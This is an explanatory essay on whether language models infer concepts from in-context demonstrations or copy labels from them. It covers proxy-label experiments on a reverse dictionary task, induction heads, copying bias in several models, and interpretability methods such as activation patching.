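# Do language models infer concepts from in-context demonstrations or copy the answers they are shown?

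## Why a correct answer does not show how the model used its examples

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). To produce a sentence, software runs the model repeatedly, adding one token to the text each time. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions across a very large body of text. A model with only this training is a base model. Chatbots are base models trained further on instructions and conversations.

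Base models can perform a task based on examples in their input, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case to complete. GPT-3 often completed it correctly. The whole input is the prompt, each worked example is a demonstration, and the final input, which has no answer yet, is the query. The word "learning" may overstate what happens. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one it met in training, and researchers still disagree.

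A convenient task for studying the question is the reverse dictionary: given a description, supply the word. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, adapted it for language models by putting an arrow between each description and its word. A short prompt in their format looks like this:

```
a small very thin pancake ⇒ crepe
Earth's natural satellite ⇒ moon
a domesticated descendant of the wolf ⇒
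```

The pancake and satellite lines are demonstrations, and the wolf line is the query. A good model continues with "dog".

### One answer, several routes

The word "dog" appears nowhere in this prompt, so the model cannot have copied it and must have learned the link between the description and the word in training. The demonstrations may only have shown that the line should end in a noun, or they may also have shaped how the model interpreted the description. When Xu and colleagues dropped the demonstrations and phrased the query in ordinary English, accuracy was on average 25.2% lower than with 24 demonstrations. So demonstrations probably help, although the change of wording may account for part of the gap. The drop is consistent with both explanations of how they help.

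Now suppose we add a demonstration that pairs the wolf description with its word, "dog", and leave the query unchanged. The right answer is still "dog", but a model can now reach it easily by finding the line that matches the query and repeating whatever follows the arrow. A model with no information about wolves or dogs could do that. A model that worked out the concept from the description would write the same word, and so would one that had memorised a dictionary. We therefore can't tell which method a model used from whether its answer is correct.

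Copying is possible in more than this contrived case, because many tasks reuse the same few labels. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, show base models a dozen sentences with invented labels. A complaint about cold soup and a rude waiter is labelled "bar", and a sentence about a gorgeous evening with old friends is labelled "foo". The query is "I would not go back to that place", and the models answer "bar". They may have inferred that "bar" marks a bad experience, or they may have found that the soup complaint was the most similar sentence and copied its label. Memorised knowledge cannot explain the answer, since nothing in training linked "bar" to bad meals, but copying and inference both can.

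In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that in tests of in-context learning, reusing a similar demonstration and integrating the whole prompt normally lead to the same output, so a correct answer is evidence only that the prompt helped. Testing on unseen cases does not settle the question either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trained two models with identical architectures to turn questions into database queries. Only one received the schema, which describes how the database is laid out. The other had to rely on memorisation, yet it still got 94% of field names right on unseen data. That experiment concerns training rather than demonstrations in a prompt, but there too, correct answers did not show how the model produced them.

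### Changing the prompt until the answers differ

The way out is to alter the prompt so that copying and inference no longer lead to the same word. Take the longer prompt and replace "dog" with the letter K:

```
a small very thin pancake ⇒ crepe
Earth's natural satellite ⇒ moon
a domesticated descendant of the wolf ⇒ K
a domesticated descendant of the wolf ⇒
```

A model that matches and repeats will write "K", while one that works from the description will write "dog". In a counterfactual test like this, the experimenter changes one thing in the input so that rival explanations predict different outputs, then sees which output appears. The "K" is a proxy label, a false label in place of the right word. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such labels in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* to find out when a model copies and when it gives the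 right word.

If the model writes "K", it may still have been able to work out "dog". The prompt pairs that same description with K, and a cooperative human reader might take K to be the list's code word for dogs.

A model may also have no correct answer in memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested whether 31 models would follow the prompt or their training by opening prompts with false statements, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asking about the same fact. It also ran the same items without the false statement. Even then, the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models recalled none of the books' authors, so when they repeated a false author, this did not show that they favored the prompt over memory. Most of the models did recall the capitals, so for those items the prompt did conflict with memory.

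Wording also had a large effect. In Qwen3-14B, the rate of memorised answers differed by 95 percentage points between a question-and-answer format and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". A counterfactual test that uses only one phrasing may therefore measure the effect of that phrasing as much as the model's general behaviour.

### Two meanings of "lookup table"

Xu and colleagues ask whether models "merely function as lookup tables". The phrase can mean two things, which need different tests.

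Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes a look-up table as a list of inputs matched with outputs, from which a system retrieves its answer instead of generating it. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, has no answer for 13 × 12. Philosophers call an extreme case Blockhead, after Ned Block, who imagined a table large enough to imitate his aunt Bertha's conversation. In a language model, training would store such a table in the weights, and retrieving an answer from it would be lookup in stored knowledge. A prompt full of demonstrations is also a table, with descriptions on the left and words on the right, and retrieving an answer from that table is lookup in the prompt.

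False labels test whether the model copies its answer from the prompt, but they do very little to test whether it retrieves the answer from stored knowledge. If the model writes "dog" despite the K, it has not copied the label, but it may have retrieved a dictionary entry that it memorised in training.

Rewording the descriptions comes closer to showing how the model used its examples. Xu and colleagues had another model, GPT-3.5, write new definitions of the same everyday objects. LLaMA3-70B, the main base model in their study, gave the right word for 83.00% of these, against 89.45% for the original descriptions. A lookup table keyed to exact wording would have had no entry for the new definitions, but a table that matched similar inputs might have handled them. Yetman considers such a table, in which an English–French translator with no entry for "kitty" would match it to "kitten" and return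 *chaton*. He argues that this system already compares inputs with learned representations of their features, so it is not an alternative to the idea that models have representations. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the model's representation of dogs depends at all on the other lines of the prompt, or whether the model already had it and any prompt would have called it up.

Stored answers can lead a model to the wrong answer. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, and the solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to solve. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, while people did better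 on the altered ones. The more closely a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more likely it was to solve the original and fail on the altered version, as one would expect if it was retrieving the old solution. None of the models ran in an extended-reasoning mode, which might have changed the figures. The prompts also contained no demonstrations, so the experiment tested only whether models look up answers in stored knowledge, not whether they look them up in the prompt.

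Made-up material is the most direct way to rule out stored knowledge, because the model cannot have memorised the answer. Yang and colleagues write prompts that define endings for invented words, with new words and endings in every prompt. In one, "big" takes the ending -or, "one" takes -um and "many" takes -nak. A demonstration gives *zud-or-um* for one big zud, and the query is for many big wugs. The prompt also separates copying from combining, since combining the definitions gives *wug-or-nak* and copying from the closest demonstration gives *wug-or-um*. However, word endings are much simpler than concepts.

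### Looking inside the model

Changing the prompt shows which answer the model finds most likely, but not the steps that led to it. To study those steps, researchers examine the model's internal workings. Each token starts as a long list of numbers, which the model's layers revise one after another. The list at a given token and layer is called a hidden state, or activation. The model converts the last layer's hidden state at the arrow after the wolf description into probabilities for the next token, so that state must already determine whether "dog", "K" or something else is most likely.

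Each layer has several attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A head reads the hidden states at its own position and earlier ones, gives some more weight than others, and adds the result to the state at its own position (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). A head at the final arrow can therefore fetch information from the K or from "moon", but no head at "moon" can read the query, which comes later. One well-known type, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

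Finding information in a hidden state does not prove that the model uses it, but activation patching can test whether it does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. Lincroft and colleagues give an example with three runs. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads a model to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads it to "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces a single hidden state with one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that state was enough to cause the shift. If the answer stays at "Rome", the information that matters was somewhere else.

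The same method works on prompts with demonstrations. Gao and Gao build pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one span, such as a single sentence or label, and move states from one prompt into the other. According to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching gives evidence of a causal contribution under a particular set-up but does not fully explain the model's algorithm.

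### Four views

Accounts of what models do with demonstrations fall into four views, which are not strictly exclusive because a model might treat different prompts differently. The copying view is that models mostly match the query to a demonstration and repeat its label. The task-recognition view is that demonstrations show the model which task to perform, and the model answers from stored knowledge. Xu and colleagues defend the contextual-inference view, which holds that models build a representation of the query concept from its relations to the other concepts in the prompt. The associative-lookup view, which Gao and Gao reach for their foo-and-bar prompts, is that models retrieve labels from the prompt but find the right one by matching the inferred meaning of the inputs rather than their wording.

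## The proxy-label test: how it is run and what it found

The main behavioural evidence for the contextual-inference view comes from an experiment that Xu and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2025. They gave a model a description with a false label and then asked it about the same description. They added increasing numbers of correct examples of other concepts to the prompt and counted how often the model repeated the false label and how often it gave the right word. If a model only finds the matching description and copies its label, the extra examples should make no difference.

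Xu and colleagues ran a forerunner of this experiment in their 2024 paper, testing 15 base models on the reverse dictionary task with two kinds of wrong prompt as controls. One paired every description in the prompt with a randomly chosen wrong word. The other shuffled the words across the whole dataset and counted an answer as correct if it matched the word newly assigned to the query, which a model could do only by luck. In both controls, the query's description did not appear in the demonstrations, so the model had no matching line to copy. The 2025 test uses a single false label, and the query repeats the description paired with that label.

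### Accuracy without false labels

To interpret the results with false labels, we need to know how often the model finds the right word when nothing in the prompt misleads it. Xu and colleagues measured this on THINGS, a database of 1,854 concepts, each a concrete object with a common name and a short definition. They used a random 20% of the concepts (about 370) for the demonstrations and the other 1,480 or so as queries, so a standard prompt never contains the description it asks about. For each total number of demonstrations, N, they ran the test five times with a new random selection each time.

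All the models were base models and received no instructions, so the pattern of the lines was their only clue to the task. The software used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. It cut the output at the first line break because a base model would otherwise keep generating new entries. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected word or one of its synonyms listed in THINGS. If a model answered "puppy" to the wolf description, it would be marked wrong unless "puppy" was listed as a synonym for "dog", so some of the recorded errors are probably near misses.

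LLaMA3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, gave the right word for 79.51% of the queries after one demonstration about an unrelated object. Another 23 demonstrations raised its accuracy to 89.45%, removing almost half of the remaining errors. Further demonstrations added very little.

The other 66 open models in the study also improved between 1 and 24 demonstrations, though they differed considerably. Larger models did better, with a correlation of 0.915 between parameter count and accuracy. In the 2024 paper, Xu and colleagues found much the same curve in an older group of models, with a marked gain from the first three demonstrations and a plateau somewhere between 12 and 24.

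The standard result also holds for later models. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, repeated the task on models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Llama-3.1 70B scored 74.56% with one demonstration and 87.95% with 24, and the smaller models also improved with more demonstrations but scored lower. The margin at one demonstration was ±4.69 percentage points, much wider than the earlier ±0.30 for LLaMA3-70B, which suggests that the choice of example can matter quite a lot when the prompt is so short. The 2026 experiments also put wrong labels into prompts, but they did so to trace which internal states carry information from the demonstrations, rather than to count copied labels.

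### Adding the false label

For the proxy-label test, Xu and colleagues took each target concept in turn and paired its description with a label of their choosing. They combined this line with N−1 correct lines about other concepts, then put the target's description at the end as the query. The label was one of four kinds:

- A random capital letter, such as K. They left out A and I, which are also English words and might bring meanings of their own.
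- A random string of lowercase letters, such as "qzvtrbk". The lengths follow a shifted Poisson distribution with a mean of 6.94 and a variance of 5.80, which roughly imitates the lengths of English words.
- An unrelated word from THINGS, such as "accordion", that appears nowhere else in the prompt.
- The correct word, "dog", as a reference.

With N=1 and the letter K, the whole prompt is two lines long:

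```
a domesticated descendant of the wolf ⇒ K
a domesticated descendant of the wolf ⇒
```

If the model writes "K", this counts as replication. It is hard to call that a mistake, because K followed the arrow in the only example and nothing in the prompt indicates that the right-hand side should name the thing described. If the model writes "dog", what it learned in training has outweighed the example. Any other answer, such as "wolf" or the next letter of the alphabet, counts as neither.

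With N=4, three correct lines join the misleading one. The examples here are illustrations:

```
a small very thin pancake ⇒ crepe
Earth's natural satellite ⇒ moon
a spiny mammal that curls into a ball ⇒ hedgehog
a domesticated descendant of the wolf ⇒ K
a domesticated descendant of the wolf ⇒
```

The answer "K" would now mean that the model still copied the matching line even though the other three suggest a different rule. "Dog" would mean that the added lines had changed the model's answer, since nothing else is different. The model could also answer "hedgehog", copying from the wrong line, perhaps because hedgehogs and dogs are both mammals. The replication count would not include this kind of copying, because it covers only the label attached to the repeated description.

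The correct word creates no conflict, but the wrong labels differ in how a model could reject them. K and "qzvtrbk" look out of place once the prompt contains a few ordinary lines, so a model could reject them on form alone. "Accordion" is a noun for a household-sized object, like many others in the list, so a model can reject it only by using the fact that accordions do not descend from wolves.

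A model is very unlikely to produce one of the false labels by accident. There are 24 possible letters and over eight billion possible strings of seven lowercase letters, so a model that writes "qzvtrbk" has copied it from the prompt. Only a full copy counts as replication. The string usually takes several tokens to write, and a partial copy would fall into neither count.

Xu and colleagues do not state where in the list the misleading line appears. In the illustration it is directly above the query. If they always put it there, its distance from the query does not change as the prompt grows. If they placed it first or at random, the false label moves further from the query, on average, as examples are added, and a more distant label may be harder to copy. They have released their code on GitHub and Zenodo, so others can rerun the test with the line in any position.

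Even with the position fixed, increasing N both adds correct lines to the prompt and reduces the false label's share of the evidence, from all of it at N=1 to a quarter at N=4 and about 4% at N=24. The experiment has no condition that varies one without the other.

### LLaMA3-70B stops copying as correct examples accumulate

Given a single misleading demonstration, LLaMA3-70B repeated the false label. As correct demonstrations of other concepts were added, it gradually switched to the right word. This happened whether the false label was a letter, a random string or an unrelated word. Xu and colleagues plotted the rates of copied and correct answers but did not list the values, so the text has no figure for the copying rate at N=1 or for the number of examples at which correct answers overtake copied ones.

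They also do not say in words how close the model came to its standard accuracy, but they criticise the smaller LLaMA3-8B for failing to return to its own, which implies that the 70B model did, or nearly did.

In the standard task, LLaMA3-70B named 79.51% of the test concepts after one example about an unrelated object. It could therefore produce "dog" or its equivalent for most concepts, yet it wrote "K" in the proxy-label test at N=1. So the copying was not generally due to the model not knowing the word. The comparison is between averages, though, so it does not show for each concept that the model both knew the word and copied the label.

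The same comparison sets a rough ceiling for the correct-answer curve, which we should expect to stay below 100% even if replication falls to zero. In the standard task with 24 demonstrations, the model still missed about one concept in ten. For those concepts, it may stop copying K and still not produce the expected word, and such an answer counts as neither correct nor a replication.

Greedy decoding shows only the model's most probable answer, so the gradual shift does not establish that its preference for the false label weakens gradually. Suppose the model gives "K" a probability of 45% and "dog" a probability of 40%. It writes "K". If one more example reverses the two figures, it writes "dog", and the score for that concept jumps from pure copying to a fully correct answer. A smooth curve over more than a thousand concepts can therefore come from abrupt switches that happen at a different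 N for each concept. Measuring how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other would require the probabilities themselves.

The plot also has bands that mark 95% confidence intervals, calculated from 10,000 resamples of the five runs. They reflect random variation in the choice of demonstrations but not the effect of the format, because every prompt uses the same arrow between description and label. Format strongly affected answers in the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, so the crossover from copying to correct answers may come at a different N in other formats.

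LLaMA3-70B does copy, and a single matching line is enough to make it do so. But it does not follow a fixed rule of finding the match and repeating its label. That rule would return "K" as reliably at N=24 as at N=1, because the matching line is still there, word for word. Something about the other lines changes which answer the model gives. This conclusion does not depend on the exact values of the curves.

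### When the repeated label is correct

The less expected result came from the reference condition, in which the line that matches the query ends in the right word, "dog". A model that looked up this line would score 100% at any prompt length, while one that ignored it and answered from its own knowledge would do as well as in the standard task. LLaMA3-70B fit neither pattern, as its accuracy declined slightly as N grew and eventually fell below the standard level.

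With a long enough prompt, the model did worse when the prompt contained the answer than when it didn't. The size of this gap again appears only in the plot, but the standard score gives a rough estimate of the errors. That score is 89.45% at N=24 and barely changes afterwards, so the model must eventually have missed about one answer in ten, or more, even though the right word appeared next to an identical description.

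Xu and colleagues attribute this to "subtle conflicts among demonstrations", in which the influence of the other concepts can outweigh that of the matching one. On this reading, the decline and the recovery from false labels have the same cause. As examples of other concepts accumulate, they weaken the influence of the one matching example, which helps when its label is false and hurts when it is true.

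The decline may have a more mundane cause that the experiment does not test, which is that the model avoids repeating words. In the rest of the list, each description and each word normally occurs only once, so a longer list gives stronger evidence that every new line brings a new word. A model that picked up this pattern would be less inclined to repeat "dog" or "K", whether or not it had understood the other concepts. One could check this by repeating some of the correct lines, such as the pancake line with "crepe" both times. If avoiding repetition causes the decline, the decline should then shrink or disappear.

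A tendency to avoid repeating labels cannot explain the whole pattern by itself. It could explain why a model doesn't answer "K", but not how it arrives at "dog". In a prompt with a false label, the right word can only come from what the model learned in training, with or without help from the other lines.

### A smaller model recovers only partly

Xu and colleagues ran the false-label test on one other model, LLaMA3-8B. It also moved gradually from copying the label to giving the right word. But it had more trouble with the misleading line, and it never regained the accuracy it had without that line. Its results also varied with the kind of label, and were particularly bad with meaningless ones, such as capital letters and random strings.

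LLaMA3-8B dropped "accordion" sooner than K, the opposite of what we would expect if the correct examples helped mainly by indicating that answers should be words. A letter stands out in a list of ordinary words, while "accordion" fits in. One possible reason for the result is that an accordion has properties that clash with the description of a dog, whereas the letter K has none. A meaningless label can serve as an arbitrary code for anything, and the smaller model may have kept using K this way. This is a guess, and the published results offer no way to check it.

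Xu and colleagues conclude from the difference between the two models that the ability to use cues from other concepts is "emergent", a term researchers usually apply to abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. The amount of training text is unlikely to explain the difference, since both models belong to the same family and Meta trained each on more than 15 trillion tokens. The larger model coped better with false labels, but a comparison of only two models cannot show whether the ability appears at a certain size or grows steadily in between. LLaMA3-8B did shift towards the right word, which looks more like a weaker form of the same behaviour than its absence.

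The paper's main text mentions 66 additional models and says that larger ones make more effective use of contextual cues, but only one of the 66, LLaMA3-8B, was given false labels. The other 65 did only the standard task. The evidence that accuracy rises with more examples therefore covers dozens of models from many developers, while the evidence that correct examples overcome a false label covers two base models from one developer. A chatbot might treat the false label as the user's mistake, or it might take more care to follow it.

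### Could the model be reciting definitions?

A correct answer in spite of the K leaves open where "dog" came from. The definitions in THINGS are linked to entries in WordNet, an electronic dictionary that has long been available to anyone, so the models may well have met many of the concepts with very similar definitions in training. Xu and colleagues ran three checks on how far the standard results depend on the original wording and the original set of concepts. LLaMA3-70B's accuracy fell in all of them:

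| Descriptions used as queries | Accuracy with 24 demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Original THINGS definitions | 89.45% |
| Definitions reworded by GPT-3.5 | 83.00% |
| THINGS definitions with all words in random order | 77.52% |
| Definitions of 21,402 WordNet concepts | 71.59% |

To reword the descriptions, the researchers prompted GPT-3.5 for three distinct, concise definitions of each of the 1,854 objects, in varied language and without the word itself. They then checked by hand that the results were diverse. However, the prompt included the original THINGS description to show which sense of the word was meant, so the new definitions are not independent of the old ones and may keep some of the words that give the object away. GPT-3.5 was also trained on large amounts of text, so it may sometimes have returned another familiar dictionary definition.

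Descriptions that people wrote without looking anything up would make a better test, and the 2024 paper comes closer to this. Xu and colleagues used 200 descriptions that people had written for an earlier study of reverse dictionaries. With a handful of examples in its prompt, LLaMA2-13B, an older and much smaller model than LLaMA3-70B, found the word for 74% of them. A RoBERTa-based system that other researchers had trained specifically for the task found 43%. Because the descriptions did not come from a dictionary, LLaMA2-13B's result is hard to explain as wholesale recitation of dictionary entries.

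Xu and colleagues shuffled 30%, 60% or all of the words in a query, so that the wolf description might become "wolf a the domesticated of descendant". With complete shuffling, LLaMA3-70B lost about 12 points. They take the loss as a sign that the model is sensitive to linguistic structure when it combines words into a concept, which seems fair. But the model kept 87% of its original accuracy, so for most objects the words were enough in any order. Few concepts fit both "domesticated" and "wolf", for example. For these objects, the task requires less composition of meaning than the full sentences suggest, and a process that matched a loose collection of words to a stored concept could often find the right one. The models in the 2024 paper depended somewhat more on word order, with an average fall of 18% under full shuffling.

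WordNet supplied the widest range of concepts, including verbs and abstract terms as well as objects. Xu and colleagues suggest that the score was lower because some concepts, such as "have", "make" and "take", are hard to describe precisely. That is plausible, and exact-match scoring may also have lowered the score, since it would reject the many words close in meaning to a common verb. The result is weaker evidence about memorisation. The definitions are as public as those of the objects, so a model could have stored either, and a lower score might mean only that it had stored fewer of them.

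In the 2024 paper, the correlation between a word's frequency and the models' success in finding it was 0.14 across all 117,659 words in WordNet. If the models answered mainly by recalling entries, one might expect them to do far better on common words, which appear in more dictionaries, glossaries and school exercises. The weak correlation is only mild evidence against recall, because a word's frequency in general text is a poor measure of how often a model has seen its definition.

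Together, the checks make it very unlikely that the model uses a table of exact definitions, but they do not rule out a table that matches similar inputs. They concern how the model finds the right word in the standard task. None of them included a false label, so they cannot explain why additional examples lead the model to give up the wrong word.

### What Xu and colleagues conclude

Their own reading is that "contextual cues about other concepts successfully guided the model in disregarding misleading information". They think the results as a whole show the "pivotal role" that relationships among concepts play in what a model infers. Later in the paper they add that the model did not infer concepts in isolation, and they connect the behaviour to the structure they found in its internal representations. They also concede that models do not necessarily use such representations when generating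 ordinary text.

Xu and colleagues added only correct lines about other concepts to the prompt, and the model's answers changed as a result. This effect is well supported for LLaMA3-70B and, with reservations, for LLaMA3-8B. It is much less certain that *relationships* among the concepts caused the change, because the correct lines differ from the misleading line in several other ways: they show that answers are words, they show that each word names the thing described, and they outnumber the misleading line.

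Xu and colleagues varied the number of other concepts in the prompt but chose them at random, so the experiment does not compare related concepts with unrelated ones. If the effect depends on relationships between concepts, three lines about foxes, cats and sheep should make the model more likely to answer "dog" instead of the false label than three lines about pancakes, moons and accordions. If the examples only make the task clear, the choice of objects should matter little.

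## The view that models match and copy

On the copying view, models generally use demonstrations as LLaMA3-70B did at N=1, by matching the query to a line and repeating its label. This view is worth taking seriously because researchers have found a mechanism inside models that does this kind of copying, and have seen models copy wrong labels on tasks the models could do.

### How an induction head copies a label

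An induction head works as a pair with another attention head in an earlier layer, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explained in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. With the two-line prompt about the wolf, it works like this:

1. At every position, the first head copies in information about the previous token. The hidden state at K now records that an arrow came before it.
2. At the final arrow, the model has to predict the next token. The second head, which is the induction head itself, searches for a position that came after an arrow and finds K.
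3. The induction head copies K to the final position, which raises the probability that the model will write "K".

Even a very small model can learn to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), a model with just two layers of one head each learned this procedure when trained to predict labels from item–label pairs. The procedure works for any tokens, so it can also copy a label the model has never seen, such as "qzvtrbk". Once the model has written the first piece of the string, the head finds that piece earlier in the prompt and copies what came next.

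The view therefore predicts replication at N=1, but matching the arrow cannot fully explain it. A head that matched only the arrow would also raise the probability of "crepe" for the wolf after a single line about pancakes. Yet LLaMA3-70B named most concepts correctly after one unrelated example, so it usually did not copy the label. Replication presumably also depends on the repeated description. Olsson and colleagues' definition allows for this, since a head may match several recent tokens as well as the current one. At N=4 the longer match is necessary, because four labels follow an arrow but only K follows "wolf" and an arrow.

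Training on ordinary text strongly rewards copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model on 41.7 billion tokens of such text. For 31.7% of those tokens, the token and the one before it had already appeared together earlier in the same stretch of text, so a model could in principle predict the token by copying. The choice of training examples also affects how much models copy. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports more blind label copying in models trained on prompts whose examples all resembled the target than in models whose training prompts also included contrasting examples.

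Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They followed 34 models through training and found that the heads formed during the same short period when the models became much better at using earlier text. One-layer models, which cannot run two heads in sequence, showed no such jump until the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers acknowledged that they had only correlations for large models. They also measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is different from solving a task from a few demonstrations.

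Larger models now also provide causal evidence, at least for copying itself. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences that they could otherwise learn from the prompt. A 3-billion-parameter model also got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

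In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) switched off these heads in models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8b. The models could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but they could still copy English words, apparently by meaning. With the heads off, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat, dropping "not without pleasure" and changing "in many cases" to "many times". So in the proxy-label test, a model probably needs these heads to copy "qzvtrbk" but might copy "accordion" without them.

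### Models that copied wrong labels

Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, ran an experiment very close to the proxy-label test three years before Xu and colleagues published theirs. They had GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, classify product reviews as positive or negative. One of the demonstrations was the query review itself, with either the right label or the wrong one. They then counted how often the model chose the label attached to that review:

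| Model | Matching review had the right label | Matching review had the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 90.8% | 73.9% |
| GPT-NeoX | 94.2% | 81.7% |

With only two labels, a model will sometimes choose the wrong one because it misjudged the review. But GPT-J classified 84.4% of reviews in this dataset correctly with ordinary, correctly labelled demonstrations. If it had ignored the matching line, it should have chosen the wrong label about 16% of the time, far less than 73.9%. So GPT-J copied the label even though it could usually classify the reviews correctly.

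The percentages are not directly comparable with those from the proxy-label test. Lyu and colleagues used a "channel" method, which chooses the label that makes the text of the review most probable, whereas LLaMA3-70B had to write the label itself. A wrong label in the Lyu test could also be the right answer for another review, while K is never the right answer in the reverse dictionary task.

Real prompts rarely contain an exact copy of the query, so Lyu and colleagues also tested near matches. They compared correct labels with random ones, first on randomly chosen reviews and then on the reviews most similar to the query. Random labels made little difference to GPT-J's accuracy with randomly chosen reviews but made it much worse with the most similar ones. The researchers concluded that a model's answer is "heavily biased" towards the labels of demonstrations very similar to the query,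 and called this the copying effect.

In Lyu and colleagues' illustration, the query calls a music player "not worth the price", and one demonstration says it "is not worth any price". The model answers "great" when that demonstration is labelled "great" and "terrible" when it is labelled "terrible". But with only three demonstrations, changing this label also changes the majority label, so the illustration is weak evidence by itself. The comparison across whole datasets is much better evidence, though a sensible learner would also give more weight to similar cases. The behaviour looks like copying because GPT-J followed the nearby label even when the review plainly contradicted it. When they switched off the attention heads most responsible for copying, accuracy rose, most of all for prompts made of the nearest reviews.

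Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, looked at copying in prompts where no demonstration matches the query. Their example is a vowel-counting task:

```
New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →
```

The right answer is 3, the number of vowels in "Florida". Ali and colleagues define a copying error as a wrong answer that also appears as a label in the prompt, so "2" and "1" would both count. This definition can include errors that weren't copied, because a model that tried to count the vowels and missed one would also write "2". Coincidence is much less likely in a task such as forming plurals, where a wrong answer that repeats another line's plural almost certainly came from that line. In three tasks where coincidence is similarly unlikely, they found that most of the errors made by three small models were copying errors.

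Ali and colleagues then looked for the neurons (single units within a layer) responsible for copying. They collected vowel-counting prompts on which a model had made a copying error, and measured the gap between the probability of the right answer and the combined probability of the labels in the prompt. They scored each neuron by raising its value from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and adding up how strongly the gap responded. They treated the neurons with the highest average scores as "copying neurons" and set them to zero. They used further vowel-counting examples to choose the layer and how many neurons to remove, up to 10%.

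Removing these neurons also helped on tasks unrelated to vowels. With one demonstration, GPT2-Small's accuracy at capitalizing letters rose from 24% to 53%. With four demonstrations, its accuracy on antonyms rose from 11% to 25%, while removing the same number of random neurons raised it only to 13%. But its accuracy at naming a country's capital did not change, and some other models lost a point or two on a few tasks. The method also worked on Mamba models, which have no attention heads, so copying does not depend on induction heads in every kind of model.

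These results are weaker evidence for the copying view than they might seem. If a model gives more right answers after its copying neurons are removed, it must already have had another way to find those answers, and copying was interfering with it.

### Copying in newer models

GPT2-Small and GPT-J are small or old by current standards, and most of the models in Ali and colleagues' tests had fewer than 3 billion parameters. More recent experiments have also found copying in newer models, though it takes several forms.

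*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B. The models saw eight demonstrations labelled "cat" and then a description of a dog. They preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. A list in which every answer is "cat" gives some reason to expect "cat" again, so this result is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. But Qwen3-8B still got only 42% right when one of the eight labels was "dog".

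Liu also replaced the labels with nonsense. When every label was "foo", the models gave "foo" a probability above 92%. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the models gave those five a combined probability of 42% to 67% and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of permitted answers. The high probability of the nonsense words is stronger evidence for this than the low probability of "dog", because in a four-animal version of the task, three of the models gave the right animal no more than about 0.2% even without demonstrations. No description in these prompts repeats the query, so the models are copying labels without an exact match to the query.

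Liu examined which answer Llama-3.2-1B favoured at each layer using the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate hidden states into word probabilities. After eight "cat" labels, the middle layers favoured "dog" almost 100% of the time, but by layer 14 of 16 this had fallen to zero. The model seems to have computed the right answer and then replaced it. If LLaMA3-70B does something similar, it may have computed "dog" in earlier layers even when it outputs a copied "K".

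One correct demonstration placed just before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect. However, the demonstration was labelled "dog", so a model that copied the most recent label would also have scored 100%.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering can copy reasoning steps as well as labels. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave such models, with up to 32 billion parameters, worked solutions to similar problems. On a 2025 mathematics competition, one worked solution reduced accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three reduced it by up to 35%. In one case, the example and the new problem both involved the digits 1 to 8. The model copied a step that split the digits into two groups that each sum to 18, though the new problem was about divisibility by 22. Wang and colleagues attribute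 the decline partly to copying and partly to the models' failure to apply useful strategies from the examples.

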